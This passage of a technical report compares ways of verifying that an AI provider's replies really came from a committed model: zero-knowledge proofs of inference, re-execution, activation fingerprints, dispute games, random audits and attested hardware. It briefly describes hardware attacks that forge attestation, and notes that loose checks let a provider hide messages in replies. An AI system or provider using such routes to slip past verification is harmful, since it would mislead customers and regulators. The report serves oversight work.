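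The theorems show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also cover a verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so the repository includes a faster one in C++ for everyday use. According to Pogorelec, the two agreed on every test proof. That is good evidence that the C++ version is correct, but it does not rule out a bug that only a carefully constructed false proof would trigger. A customer with a lot at stake could run the slow verifier as well.

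Pogorelec also reports that the developers do not promise that the protocol is exactly the same in the paper, in Lean and in the running code. Someone has to compare the three by hand, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help. FlashProve's target of 128-bit security also depends on the hash function BLAKE2 being secure, which no Lean proof can show.

No part of the prover is formally verified. This does not threaten soundness, because a sound verifier rejects a false proof whether it comes from a bug or an attack. But zero knowledge requires the prover to use fresh random numbers correctly. If a bug made it reuse them, the proofs would still pass verification but could gradually reveal a closed model's weights.

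## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

If the proof attached to a model's reply verifies and the proof system is sound, the committed weights produced that reply from the stated input under the stated rules. A customer who checks the proof probably also wants to know whether the right model answered the question properly, which the proof does not establish.

### Whose model it is, and how good

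A commitment fixes one set of weights but doesn't show who trained them or how well they work. A company could commit to a poor model, or to someone else's open-weight model under a new name, and every proof would still verify. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof for a large declared architecture does not guarantee that a genuinely large model produced the reply.

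Liang and colleagues present a GKR protocol for polynomial transformers in which a trusted registrar checks a model's declared structure before publishing its identifier. They state that their proofs do not establish that this registration is correct or that the model is good.

For an open-weight model, a customer can compare the commitment with the public release. If the commitment also contains the provider's random numbers, as FlashProve's does, the provider can publish them because the weights are already public.

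Closed models need another kind of evidence. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed linking the commitment to test results. The provider runs the model on a benchmark and publishes

(Π, C, s),

where s is the score, C is the weight commitment and Π is a proof that the committed weights achieve that score. Each later reply y to a prompt x comes with its own proof π, as (x, y, π, C). If C is the same in both, the model that answered is the model that earned the score.

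The provider can publish the model's answers to all the test questions, along with the proofs. Outsiders can then use the answers to check other things, such as whether a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. But competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the provider can prove only the final score and keep the answers private, but then someone has to audit the code that calculates the score.

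South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including the language model nanoGPT, which they ran on a sample of programming problems with a separate proof for every token. FlashProve makes the method affordable for much larger models. If each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems and its solution fit in 1,024 tokens, one H100 could generate all the proofs in about 3.4 hours, using FlashProve's looser check for whole replies. At $3 per hour, that would cost about $10. The proofs would total about 25 GB and take over six hours to check, so a single merged proof would be more convenient.

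*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern the use of AI models, appeared about two months before FlashProve. It rated proofs of inference as still needing research and development because of their overhead. That rating is now too pessimistic for evaluations, because the provider has to prove each test only once per model.

A provider could still train on a benchmark's answers before committing to the weights. The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* makes this harder, because the auditor picks the test texts after the commitment. But the protocol proves only a single score for how well the model predicts those texts, which is weak evidence about whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

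Attested hardware can also link a model to its benchmark results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits in which an evaluator runs safety benchmarks on such hardware, so that outsiders can check which model was tested. If the audit also recorded the weight commitment, customers could connect its results to replies they later verify cryptographically. Whichever method evaluators use, they should also record the system prompt and decoding policy, because the same weights can behave quite differently under different instructions.

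### The proved model and the served model

Proofs of inference usually apply to an integer version of the model, while the provider may be serving a floating-point version. The two versions give most tokens similar scores, but sometimes the top two candidates are closer together than the rounding error. For example, the floating-point model might score "big" at 12.31 and "large" at 12.28, and the integer model might score them at 12.27 and 12.30. The provider would then have served "big" honestly, even though a strict proof requires "large".

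The disagreement does not carry over to later positions, because the prover runs the integer model over the reply as served. At the next position, the model predicts what follows "big". But disagreements are common enough that an honest provider's long reply would almost never match the integer model's predictions at every position.

A provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer model, because the prover can then reproduce the served run exactly. *DiFR* (2025), which covers checking inference when results vary between runs, reports that exact reproduction is rarely achievable in practice with floating-point models. However, the integer model's replies differ slightly from the floating-point model's and are often slightly less accurate.

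The alternative is to accept any token whose score is close enough to the highest one. South and colleagues likewise allow for "accuracy bounds" when a provider proves an old reply. With a tolerance of 0.1, both "big" and "large" would pass, and the provider could choose either. If a tenth of the positions in a 360-token reply had two acceptable tokens, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, acceptable replies. A provider could pick one that favours a product or carries a hidden message.

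The verifier can reduce this freedom by also limiting how many tokens may differ from the integer model's first choice. At FlashProve's lower disagreement rate of 6.8%, an honest 360-token reply would contain about 24 such tokens. If disagreements occurred independently, it would rarely contain more than 40. A limit would still let a dishonest provider change some tokens, so when the stakes are high, it is better to serve the integer model and check every token strictly.

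### Tokenizer, hidden instructions and tools

A valid proof may not cover the conversion of text into numbers. In the GKR protocol of Liang and colleagues, the proof starts from the vectors that represent the input, so it doesn't cover the tokens. The client has to make sure that these vectors match the prompt. Otherwise the provider could prove a correct run on a different prompt.

The customer can easily run the tokenizer themselves. They download it once, check its hash against the registry and use it to convert the prompt into token numbers. When the proof arrives, they use the tokenizer to convert the reply's proved token numbers back into text.

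A system prompt is harder to check if the provider wants to keep it secret. The provider could publish a commitment to it and prove, in zero knowledge, that the model's input was the committed text followed by the customer's prompt. The customer could then check that the system prompt was the same as yesterday's, or the same as in the published evaluation, without learning what it says. The same method would work for hidden reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

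When a model calls a tool such as a web search, the result becomes part of its input. A proof of the forward pass shows how the model responded to that result, but the provider may have invented it. zkAgent prevents this with additional proofs for web data and programs, though a genuine web page can still contain false information.

### Sampling

Greedy decoding allows only one token at each position. If the model draws tokens at random, any token with a nonzero probability could be a legitimate result, so a provider could pick the one it preferred and claim it was drawn at random.

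Committed randomness prevents this. Before the model generates anything, the two sides fix a seed. Hashing the seed with a position number gives a number u between 0 and 1 for that position. The candidate tokens divide this range in proportion to their probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Values of u that select it |
|---|---|---|
| "big" | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| "large" | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| "huge" | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |

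If u is 0.62, the only valid token is "large". The prover shows that the probabilities listed before "large" sum to at most 0.62, and that adding the probability of "large" brings the total above 0.62. Range checks can prove both comparisons. Gong and colleagues assume a public, committed seed of this kind in the systems they study, so the same prompt, weights and seed always give the same reply.

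Whoever chooses the seed can influence the reply. A provider that could try 1,000 seeds would have a 63% chance of getting a reply that the model produces only once in 1,000 attempts. In Sable, the client's nonce prevents this. But a client could run an open-weight model itself, try nonces until the model produced something outrageous, then send the provider that nonce and show the resulting proof to a newspaper.

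To convince third parties, both sides should contribute to the seed. The provider first commits to a secret number, the client then sends a nonce, and the seed is a hash of both. A provider that dislikes the result can still abort and claim a technical fault, so the client should require the next attempt to use the same seed.

Proving the sampling step can also expose accidental errors. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's inference service that prevented it from sampling the most likely tokens. Replies to English prompts sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors, yet the bug went undetected for weeks. If the model's scores were correct and only the choice of token was wrong, a proof of the forward pass alone would not have caught the bug.

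### Truth, safety and other runs

A valid proof establishes that a reply came from a particular model. If that model's most likely answer to a medical question is wrong, the provider can prove that the model produced it as easily as if it were right. Evidence that the model is accurate or safe has to come from evaluations, which are statistical. A model that solves 88% of test problems gets the other 12% wrong, and each of those wrong answers can have a valid proof.

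A proof also covers only one reply. A provider could serve the advertised model to customers who ask for proofs and a cheaper one to everyone else. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the provider, perhaps at random, to prove replies it has already given. If 1% of replies came from a substitute, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the provider cannot predict the challenges and a failure to produce a proof counts against it.

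No set of proofs can show that the provider ran nothing else. It might also have passed the prompt to a second model or used the same machines to train a new one. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees provable inference as a way for regulators to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. To rule out other uses, regulators would also need a complete record of what the chips did.

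*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting this record with network taps, which capture traffic between machines, and optionally by checking the machines' memory. Inspectors would then examine random samples of the record in an isolated environment. Under the proposal, zero-knowledge proofs might later replace this last step if they mature enough.

### Mistakes in the implementation

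All of these guarantees assume that the software implements the protocol correctly. *zkFuzz* (2025), which presents a testing tool for proof circuits, distinguishes two kinds of mistake in a circuit's equations. An under-constrained circuit breaks soundness because a missing restriction, such as a range check, allows a false result to satisfy all the equations. An over-constrained circuit breaks completeness because it rejects some correct results.

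Ordinary tests easily overlook a missing constraint, because an honest prover still gets the right result and a valid proof. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, therefore built a tool that introduces faults into a zkVM's run to imitate a malicious prover. They found eleven soundness and completeness bugs in three of the six zkVMs they tested, including the flaw in RISC Zero's memory check. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) presents a tool that searches the constraints for inputs that allow more than one result.

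zkSecurity ran the same programs on several zkVMs and a reference simulator, and found seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. None of them let a false proof through. Some prevented the zkVM from proving a valid program. In other cases the zkVM departed from the processor's specification while running a program, but the prover or verifier then rejected the run. OpenVM's prover once reported success for a proof that later failed verification, so a provider should run the verifier before sending a proof to a customer.

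zkSecurity reports finding soundness bugs in two zkVMs, OpenVM and the sumcheck-based Jolt. In July 2026 it described a critical bug that its AI auditor had found in OpenVM's check of pairings, an operation on elliptic curves. The check accepted a value from the prover without fully validating it, and OpenVM's developers fixed this in version 1.6.0. A bug like this could affect an agent's program that verifies inference proofs inside a zkVM, because verifying a KZG opening requires a pairing check.

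AI auditors miss some bugs. Another of zkSecurity's tools, for circuits written in the language Circom, detected up to 66 of 70 known bugs when directed to the faulty circuits, but at most 40 of 56 when it had to search whole codebases.

Code written for a particular proof can have mistakes too. In 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys. The security company Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's Rust code to produce a proof of a better result, without any advance in quantum computing (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google has fixed the code, and its scientific claims are unaffected. A program that runs a language model in a zkVM could have similar bugs, and its code commitment would identify the program without revealing them.

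A flawed Fiat–Shamir transform can break soundness even when every equation is right. The hash that produces a challenge has to cover everything that came before it. For round j of a sumcheck, Liang and colleagues give the challenge as

rⱼ = H(domain, statement, weight commitments, m₁, r₁, …, mⱼ),

where the m's are the prover's messages, the r's are the challenges and "domain" is a label for the protocol. If the software leaves one of these items out of the hash, a prover may be able to change it after learning the challenge. Inference provers offer many opportunities for this mistake, since each of their many sumchecks needs its own series of challenges.

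The tools in *zkFuzz* and *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* check only the constraints, so they do not test for such flaws. Inference provers also have their own constraints for softmax, normalisation and rounding, which tests of a zkVM's instructions do not cover.

### What formal verification can settle

Unlike testing, a formal proof can rule out every bug of a certain kind, within the limits of its theorem. The Lean proofs for FlashProve cover the protocol and a slow reference verifier. Succinct and the software company Nethermind proved that the constraints for the core instructions of SP1 Hypercube's processor are sound.

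They did not try to prove completeness, so their work did not rule out a bug that zkSecurity describes, in which SP1 could not prove a valid jump instruction. The Ethereum Foundation noted that an attacker could use the bug for denial of service. In an inference service, the equivalent would be a prompt whose reply the provider cannot prove.

A theorem also depends on its definitions and assumptions. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports using Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for expert review. Lean can confirm that a verifier accepts only runs that meet a formal definition of correct inference, but people still have to judge whether that definition uses the right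 rounding rule and covers the whole reply.

They also have to check that the deployed program matches the one in the theorem. Comparing it with a second verifier, as FlashProve did, helps expose mistakes. But if both verifiers check the same incomplete set of constraints, they will accept the same false proof.

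## When is re-running the model the better check?

Anyone who has the weights can check a reply without a proof system by running the model again on the same input and comparing the results. This is called re-execution. It needs only ordinary inference software, so a missing constraint or a faulty Fiat–Shamir transform cannot undermine it. It also applies to the floating-point model the customer used, whereas most proofs of inference apply to an integer version.

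The checker needs the weights in the exact format the provider used, and hardware comparable to the provider's. They also need a record of the complete input, the sampling settings and the random seed. Even then, a second run may give different numbers.

### Why the numbers vary

Floating-point rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added, especially when large terms cancel. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.3, 0.3 and −100, whose exact sum is 0.6. If it adds from left to right, 100.3 rounds to 100, the second 0.3 is rounded away in the same way, and the total is 0. If it adds the first two terms and the last two separately, it gets 100 and −99.7, and the total is 0.3.

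A GPU splits each long sum in a matrix product among many small units and then combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU), which the software chooses to suit the shape of the matrices. That shape depends partly on how many customers' requests the provider is processing together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times of day.

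Software updates have a similar effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports differences of 1 to 5 per cent in a model's internal vectors between two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs.

If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks and everything after it. A checker therefore feeds the served reply back into the model and compares the numbers at each position, instead of generating a new reply.

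### Reproducing every bit

Much of this variation is predictable. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. In prefill, batch size also made no difference for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

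The exceptions were a few kernels for integer-quantised weights, which use atomic additions. Each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions varies from run to run. Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with another.

A provider that avoids atomic additions can therefore make its service reproducible by keeping a log. Most entries rarely change, and the batch size adds one integer per forward pass. The provider also records a hash of one vector late in the computation, such as the last layer's output at the last token. Nearly all of the earlier computation affects that vector, so the checker can recompute it and compare hashes without the full trace.

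The checker does not need the same GPU, because Cankaya's emulator reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It copies the order in which each kernel adds numbers, the way the GPU's matrix units cut off low-order digits, and the GPU's approximate exponentials, which it looks up in a 4 GB table. In tests on Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values recorded in an attention block at 4,000 tokens. It also matched the feed-forward block on four types of Nvidia GPU. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models or chips from makers other than Nvidia.

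Providers can instead use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya, an early set from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels in its V4 model. These kernels make replies easier to reproduce, but they also remove a clue that inspectors could use to detect requests secretly added to a batch. With ordinary kernels, the added requests may change the numbers in the declared replies.

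### Why checking takes less time than generating

For every token it generates, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which is 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format. An H100 reads about 3.3 TB per second, so a 200-token reply takes at least one second. Checking or proving a finished reply takes only one prefill pass, which reads the weights once. With a 1,000-token prompt, the arithmetic for that pass takes about 40 milliseconds if the GPU runs at half its peak speed.

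The saving in GPU time is smaller on a busy server. If the server generates replies for 32 customers at once, each read of the weights serves all 32 replies, and one reply's share of the second of GPU time falls to about 30 milliseconds. Checking a reply then takes only slightly less GPU time than generating it.

A bit-for-bit check on a GPU may lose all of the saving from using a single prefill pass. Prefill and decoding use different kernels and round differently, so the checker has to repeat the decoding steps as the provider ran them. A single prefill pass is enough only if the comparison allows for rounding differences.

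### Compact fingerprints of activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that tolerates rounding. While generating a reply, the provider saves a fingerprint of the last layer's activations for every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the activations themselves (32 × 4,096 numbers of two bytes each).

It keeps only the 128 largest values, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. Small numbers are often what is left when two large ones nearly cancel, as in the example above, where the total came out as 0 instead of 0.6.

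The provider constructs a polynomial that gives the right value at each position, because storing each position would take more space than storing the values. Just as two points determine a line, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. At two bytes each, the coefficients take 256 bytes, and two more bytes hold a number used to shorten the positions.

The checker runs the prompt and reply through the model, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial's. The check fails if too many values differ in their exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters on thousands of replies. The method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never rejected an honest run, even when the checker used a different type of GPU. They say checking can be up to 100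 times faster than the original inference.

However, matching activations do not show which model wrote the text. The laundering attack that Song describes for proofs works here too, unless the checker also compares each token with the model's scores.

Ong and colleagues dismiss cryptographic proofs partly because, by their calculation, zkLLM would take 23 days to commit to a 2,000-token reply and another 18 days to validate it. This overstates how slow proofs were in early 2025. They multiply 986 and 803 seconds by the number of tokens, but the 803 seconds already cover a whole pass over 2,048 tokens, and they are proving time, not checking time.

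### Paying strangers to re-run the model

A customer without GPUs has to rely on someone else to re-run the model. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that pays independent operators to check each other's work. When nearly all replies are honest, an operator could save money by approving everything without running the model.

VeriLLM discourages this by requiring each operator to run the prompt and reply through the model in one prefill pass and commit to the resulting activations before seeing anyone else's. A public random process then picks a few activations for the operators to reveal. A smart contract compares these, allowing for rounding, and penalises operators whose numbers are too far off. Anyone who disputes the result can send it once to a new random group of operators.

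The system depends on most operators in the whole network being honest. A dishonest majority could approve a false reply, whereas a sound proof system rejects false statements however many parties are dishonest. Every operator also needs the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues put the cost of a check at about 1 per cent of the cost of inference. Their formula divides prompt tokens by total tokens, which gives 1 per cent only if the prompt is 1 per cent of the total. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply, it gives 83 per cent. The formula is also wrong in principle, because the checker has to process the reply as well as the prompt. The saving comes from replacing decoding with prefill, and its size depends on how busy the provider's server is.

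### Opening a few random paths

Anchuri and colleagues propose a compromise between re-execution and a full proof. The provider runs the model normally and commits to the execution trace with a tree of hashes. The client then randomly selects one number in the output layer, one of the numbers that feed into it, and so on back to the input. At each step, the provider reveals the activations and weights that produced the selected number, with hashes to show they match its commitments. The client then repeats that small calculation.

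The path has to reach the input because a single random check would often miss a substitution. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the activations differed much less in early layers than in late ones.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | 5.8 ms to commit to the trace | 388.3 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verification | 12 ms | 2.36 s |

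The figures are for Llama-2-7B, and both systems ran on the same computer. The trace had 192 matrices with 64 rows each, so the text was probably only 64 tokens long. Committing to the trace of a longer text would take longer, but the difference from zkLLM would still be very large.

Checking random paths gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations for the chat model, and none of about 3.5 million random paths came close to passing. But a provider can run the right model and change a single number. If that number is in a layer of 4,096 numbers, one path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. A 95 per cent chance of reaching it would take over 12,000 paths and about 42 GB of data.

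A cheating provider could exploit this by raising only the final score of the token it prefers. Anchuri and colleagues say that protecting language models against arbitrary cheating is still an open problem. They recommend the method for detecting routine substitution, where the client has many chances to catch the provider.

As with Lim and Yong's partial proofs, the random choice has to come from outside the provider, after the provider commits. Each path also reveals some of the weights, so the method in its current form does not suit closed models.

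### Dispute games

If two parties have both run the model and disagree about the result, a referee can settle the dispute by re-running a single step. Suppose the computation has 16 steps. The referee asks both parties for their state after step 8, and the two states match. The referee then asks about step 12, where the states differ, step 10, where they match, and step 11, where they differ. The error must be in step 11, so the referee repeats only that step. Each question halves the range of steps that could contain the error, so a computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 questions.

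In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each entry in a party's committed trace contains one activation and a hash of all the earlier ones, so if the parties agree on an entry, they agree on everything before it. At the end, they reveal the weights and activations that feed into the first disputed number, and the referee calculates that number. The correct claim always wins if at least one party is honest.

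Both parties must use exactly the same arithmetic. Otherwise two honest parties with different GPUs would disagree at the first rounding difference, and the referee would have to rule against one of them. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) describes an earlier system, opML, that avoids this by compiling inference for a virtual processor that always gives the same result.

In the dispute games that blockchain services use, a provider posts a result, which becomes final unless someone challenges it in time. The challenge period is seven days on Optimism, a service that processes Ethereum transactions off the main chain. That is too long for a customer who wants to act on a reply immediately.

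The method also fails if nobody checks the results. Virani says an undisputed result requires a single hash check, but this leaves out the challengers' work. A challenger cannot recognise a false reply without re-running the model, and gets little reward for doing so if the provider rarely cheats.

### When a proof becomes cheaper

Pogorelec reports that a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as prefill. Re-running the model on a finished reply is also a prefill pass, so one proof takes as much GPU time as about 72 re-runs. If fewer than 72 parties want to check a reply and all of them can have the weights, re-running the model separately takes less total computation than producing one proof for them to share. This break-even point rises to 94 parties at the heaviest load Pogorelec reports, and to about 450 when the provider proves a single request rather than a batch.

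This calculation leaves out the cost of checking the proof. Replaying a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick takes about 0.13 GPU-seconds, or 0.011 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. Checking the proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread, or about 0.023 cents at 4 cents per hour. If every party rents its computers, checking a proof costs more than a replay, so the proof never becomes the cheaper option. For customers with an idle laptop, though, checking costs almost nothing.

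Re-running is only this cheap on a server that already has the model loaded. A customer who rents eight H100s for ten minutes to load Maverick and check one reply would pay about $4, while the proof costs the provider about 0.8 cents. At these prices, a single checker would need to check about 500 replies in one session before re-running became cheaper. Re-running therefore suits competitors, auditors and large customers who run the model anyway, and proofs suit people who occasionally check one reply.

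The two methods also put the cost on different people. The provider pays for a proof, while each checker pays for their own replay.

If the weights are secret, outsiders cannot re-run the model. The provider can let an auditor check that the weights match the public commitment and then re-run the model on the provider's premises. The auditor may be able to check thousands of replies in the time it takes to prove a few dozen, but everyone else must trust the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets the public check a reply without relying on an auditor or seeing the weights. Attested hardware can also keep the weights private, but it requires trust in the chip's maker.

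### Auditing a sample

Checking a random sample of replies is enough to make cheating risky for a provider. At the end of each day, the provider could hash all its prompts, replies and settings into a tree and publish the root. A public source of randomness would then select 1 per cent of the replies, and the provider would have to prove them or let an auditor re-run them. The selection has to come after the root is published, so that the provider cannot predict which replies will be checked. Customers also need to confirm that the replies they received are in the tree, or the provider could put honest replies in the tree and send out different ones.

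If the provider altered 300 replies, each has a 99 per cent chance of escaping selection. The probability that the audit finds at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This depends on how many replies the provider altered, and hardly at all on how many it served.

| Altered replies | Checking 1% | Checking 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.99% | 95% |

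When proving costs 72 times as much as inference, proving 1 per cent of replies adds 72 per cent to the cost of serving all replies, while re-running the same 1 per cent adds only 1 per cent. Proving 0.1 per cent of replies adds 7.2 per cent, which many providers could afford, and still catches large-scale substitution. These figures use the cost of prefill as the cost of inference. For requests with longer replies, proving might cost 17 times as much as inference, so proving 1 per cent of them would add 17 per cent.

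Cankaya calculates that an auditor could check even a very large service on ordinary processors. In the example, the auditor re-runs a daily sample of 3,200 sequences, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model with 100 billion active parameters. The arithmetic alone would keep about three server processors busy, and emulating a GPU's rounding would multiply that number by at least ten. If 0.1 per cent of the provider's records were false, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

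That percentage applies only if the false records are scattered at random, but a provider could falsify whole batches. Cankaya's sample consists of 50 batches of 64 sequences, so the auditor would then have only 50 independent chances to find a false record, and the probability of detection would fall to about 5 per cent. An auditor should therefore draw each sequence from a different batch, or check many more batches.

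Sampling works best against a provider that cheats routinely to save money. If 1 per cent of replies are checked, the penalty has to be more than 100 times what the provider gains from altering one reply. If a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per reply, a fine of more than 10 cents for each altered reply caught would be enough. Virani gives the example of an AI agent that manages $50,000. If a single false reply could let someone steal that money, the fine would have to exceed $5 million, and the audit would still have a 99 per cent chance of missing the false reply. The customer needs to have a reply like that checked before acting on it.

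The table compares the methods, with costs relative to a single replay unless it gives another unit.

| Check | Trust needed | Who sees the weights | Cost | Delay | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | None for the checker; others must trust the checker | The checker | At least 1 per checker, plus loading the model | Seconds once the model is loaded | Exact, for the model as served |
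| Re-run with TOPLOC fingerprints | The same | The checker | About 1 per checker, plus 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The same | Strong in tests, within a tolerance for rounding |
| VeriLLM | An honest majority of operators | All operators | About 1 per operator | One round of checks, or two after a dispute | Strong if the majority is honest, within a tolerance |
| Random path | None | The client sees a small part | Milliseconds and about 3.4 MB per path | Under a second | Good against another model, weak against a small change |
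| Dispute game | One honest challenger | All challengers; the referee sees a small part | About 1 per challenger | Seven days on Optimism | Exact, if someone challenges |
| Audit of 1% by re-running | The auditor | The auditor | 0.01 per reply served | Until the next audit | 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 altered replies |
| Audit of 1% by proof | None | Nobody outside the provider, if the proof is zero-knowledge | 0.72 per reply served | Until the next audit | The same, for the integer model |
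| Proof of every reply | None | Nobody outside the provider, if the proof is zero-knowledge | 72 per reply, shared by all checkers | One to four minutes with FlashProve | Near certainty, for the integer model |

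## Which uses justify a proof rather than attested hardware?

Attested hardware can show which software answered a request while keeping the weights secret and adding almost no delay, but its users have to trust the chip's maker and, as recent attacks have shown, anyone who can open the server. A proof requires neither kind of trust, but it takes minutes to generate and uses many times more computation.

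### How attestation works

Attested hardware runs programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware encrypts this memory and also provides evidence of what is running in it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the process for its GPUs, which in outline works as follows:

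1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a private signing key into the chip, where no software can read it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads. A common method is to update a running hash, m ← H(m ‖ H(component)), for each component, so a change to any component or to their order changes the final value.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the chip signs the nonce and the measurement.
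4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with an expected value.
5. If both are right, the verifier releases its secrets, such as a prompt or the key that decrypts the model's weights.

The measurement, like a code commitment, is a short fingerprint of a program that a verifier compares with a value published in advance. As evidence that the program ran, a zkVM gives a mathematical proof, while a chip gives a signed statement. Anyone who extracts a genuine chip's key, or gets the chip to sign a false measurement, can produce a statement that passes every check.

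According to NVIDIA, attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so the chip's report is not tied to any particular reply. To link replies to the report, the attested program can create a key pair, put the public key in the report, and use the private key to sign replies or secure the connection. The program must also check a hash of the weights it loads, for the same reason a zkVM program must.

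These checks have caught a substitution. *Is private inference real yet?*, a registry that tests attested services daily, reports that on 5 May 2026 a client asked for DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the service had silently switched to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

### The overhead of confidential GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, but the loss reached 30 to 40 per cent with standard software.

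Protection hardly slows the arithmetic, and most of the lost time goes into communication, because the processor and the GPU have to encrypt everything they exchange. Each instruction to start a routine on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that imitated one step of decoding, protection raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the processor started 181 routines separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it sent the whole step as one recorded sequence.

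Other measurements fall between these extremes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, cover different GPUs.

| Source | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX PRO 6000 | 13–27% |

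Yin and Wang's figures are the highest of the typical results. Software configuration is a more likely reason than commercial interest, because they work for Phala, which sells attested inference and would benefit from lower figures. Even a 27 per cent loss is tiny compared with FlashProve's overhead of 72 times.

### Attacks on the hardware

Asad and Grunseid say that confidential computing keeps out people with physical access to the server, but they did not test this, and chip makers promise less. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responded that physical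 attacks are outside the scope of its protection and that it plans no mitigation.

The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) interferes with a machine's memory, which TEE.fail only observed. It requires $159 of parts and one brief visit to the machine, and can then be carried out in software. On Intel's current server technology, it let a machine running software of the attackers' choice pass attestation as if it were running the approved software. An inference provider could use this to serve a cheaper model and still present a valid report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack of its kind to tamper with an up-to-date Intel system of this type, since earlier ones had only read data.

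De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that data-centre staff, people who handle the hardware in transit and authorities who can compel access could all carry out such an attack. Physical access isn't always necessary. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's technology that can also forge valid attestation reports.

A genuine attestation report may also come from a different machine than the one the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker can let the client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

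Attackers of commercial services have used easier routes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at companies that sell attested inference. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in the model-serving software inside the protected area to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November 2026. In the second case the hardware worked as designed, because attestation identifies which software was loaded, not whether it is safe. A flawed program in a zkVM would have the same problem.

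Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. He says four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a weakness in the encryption of another provider, Venice. In one snapshot of the daily registry, only one of 22 listed models passed every automated check, although some of the others failed because they were offline or the connection timed out.

### The two methods side by side

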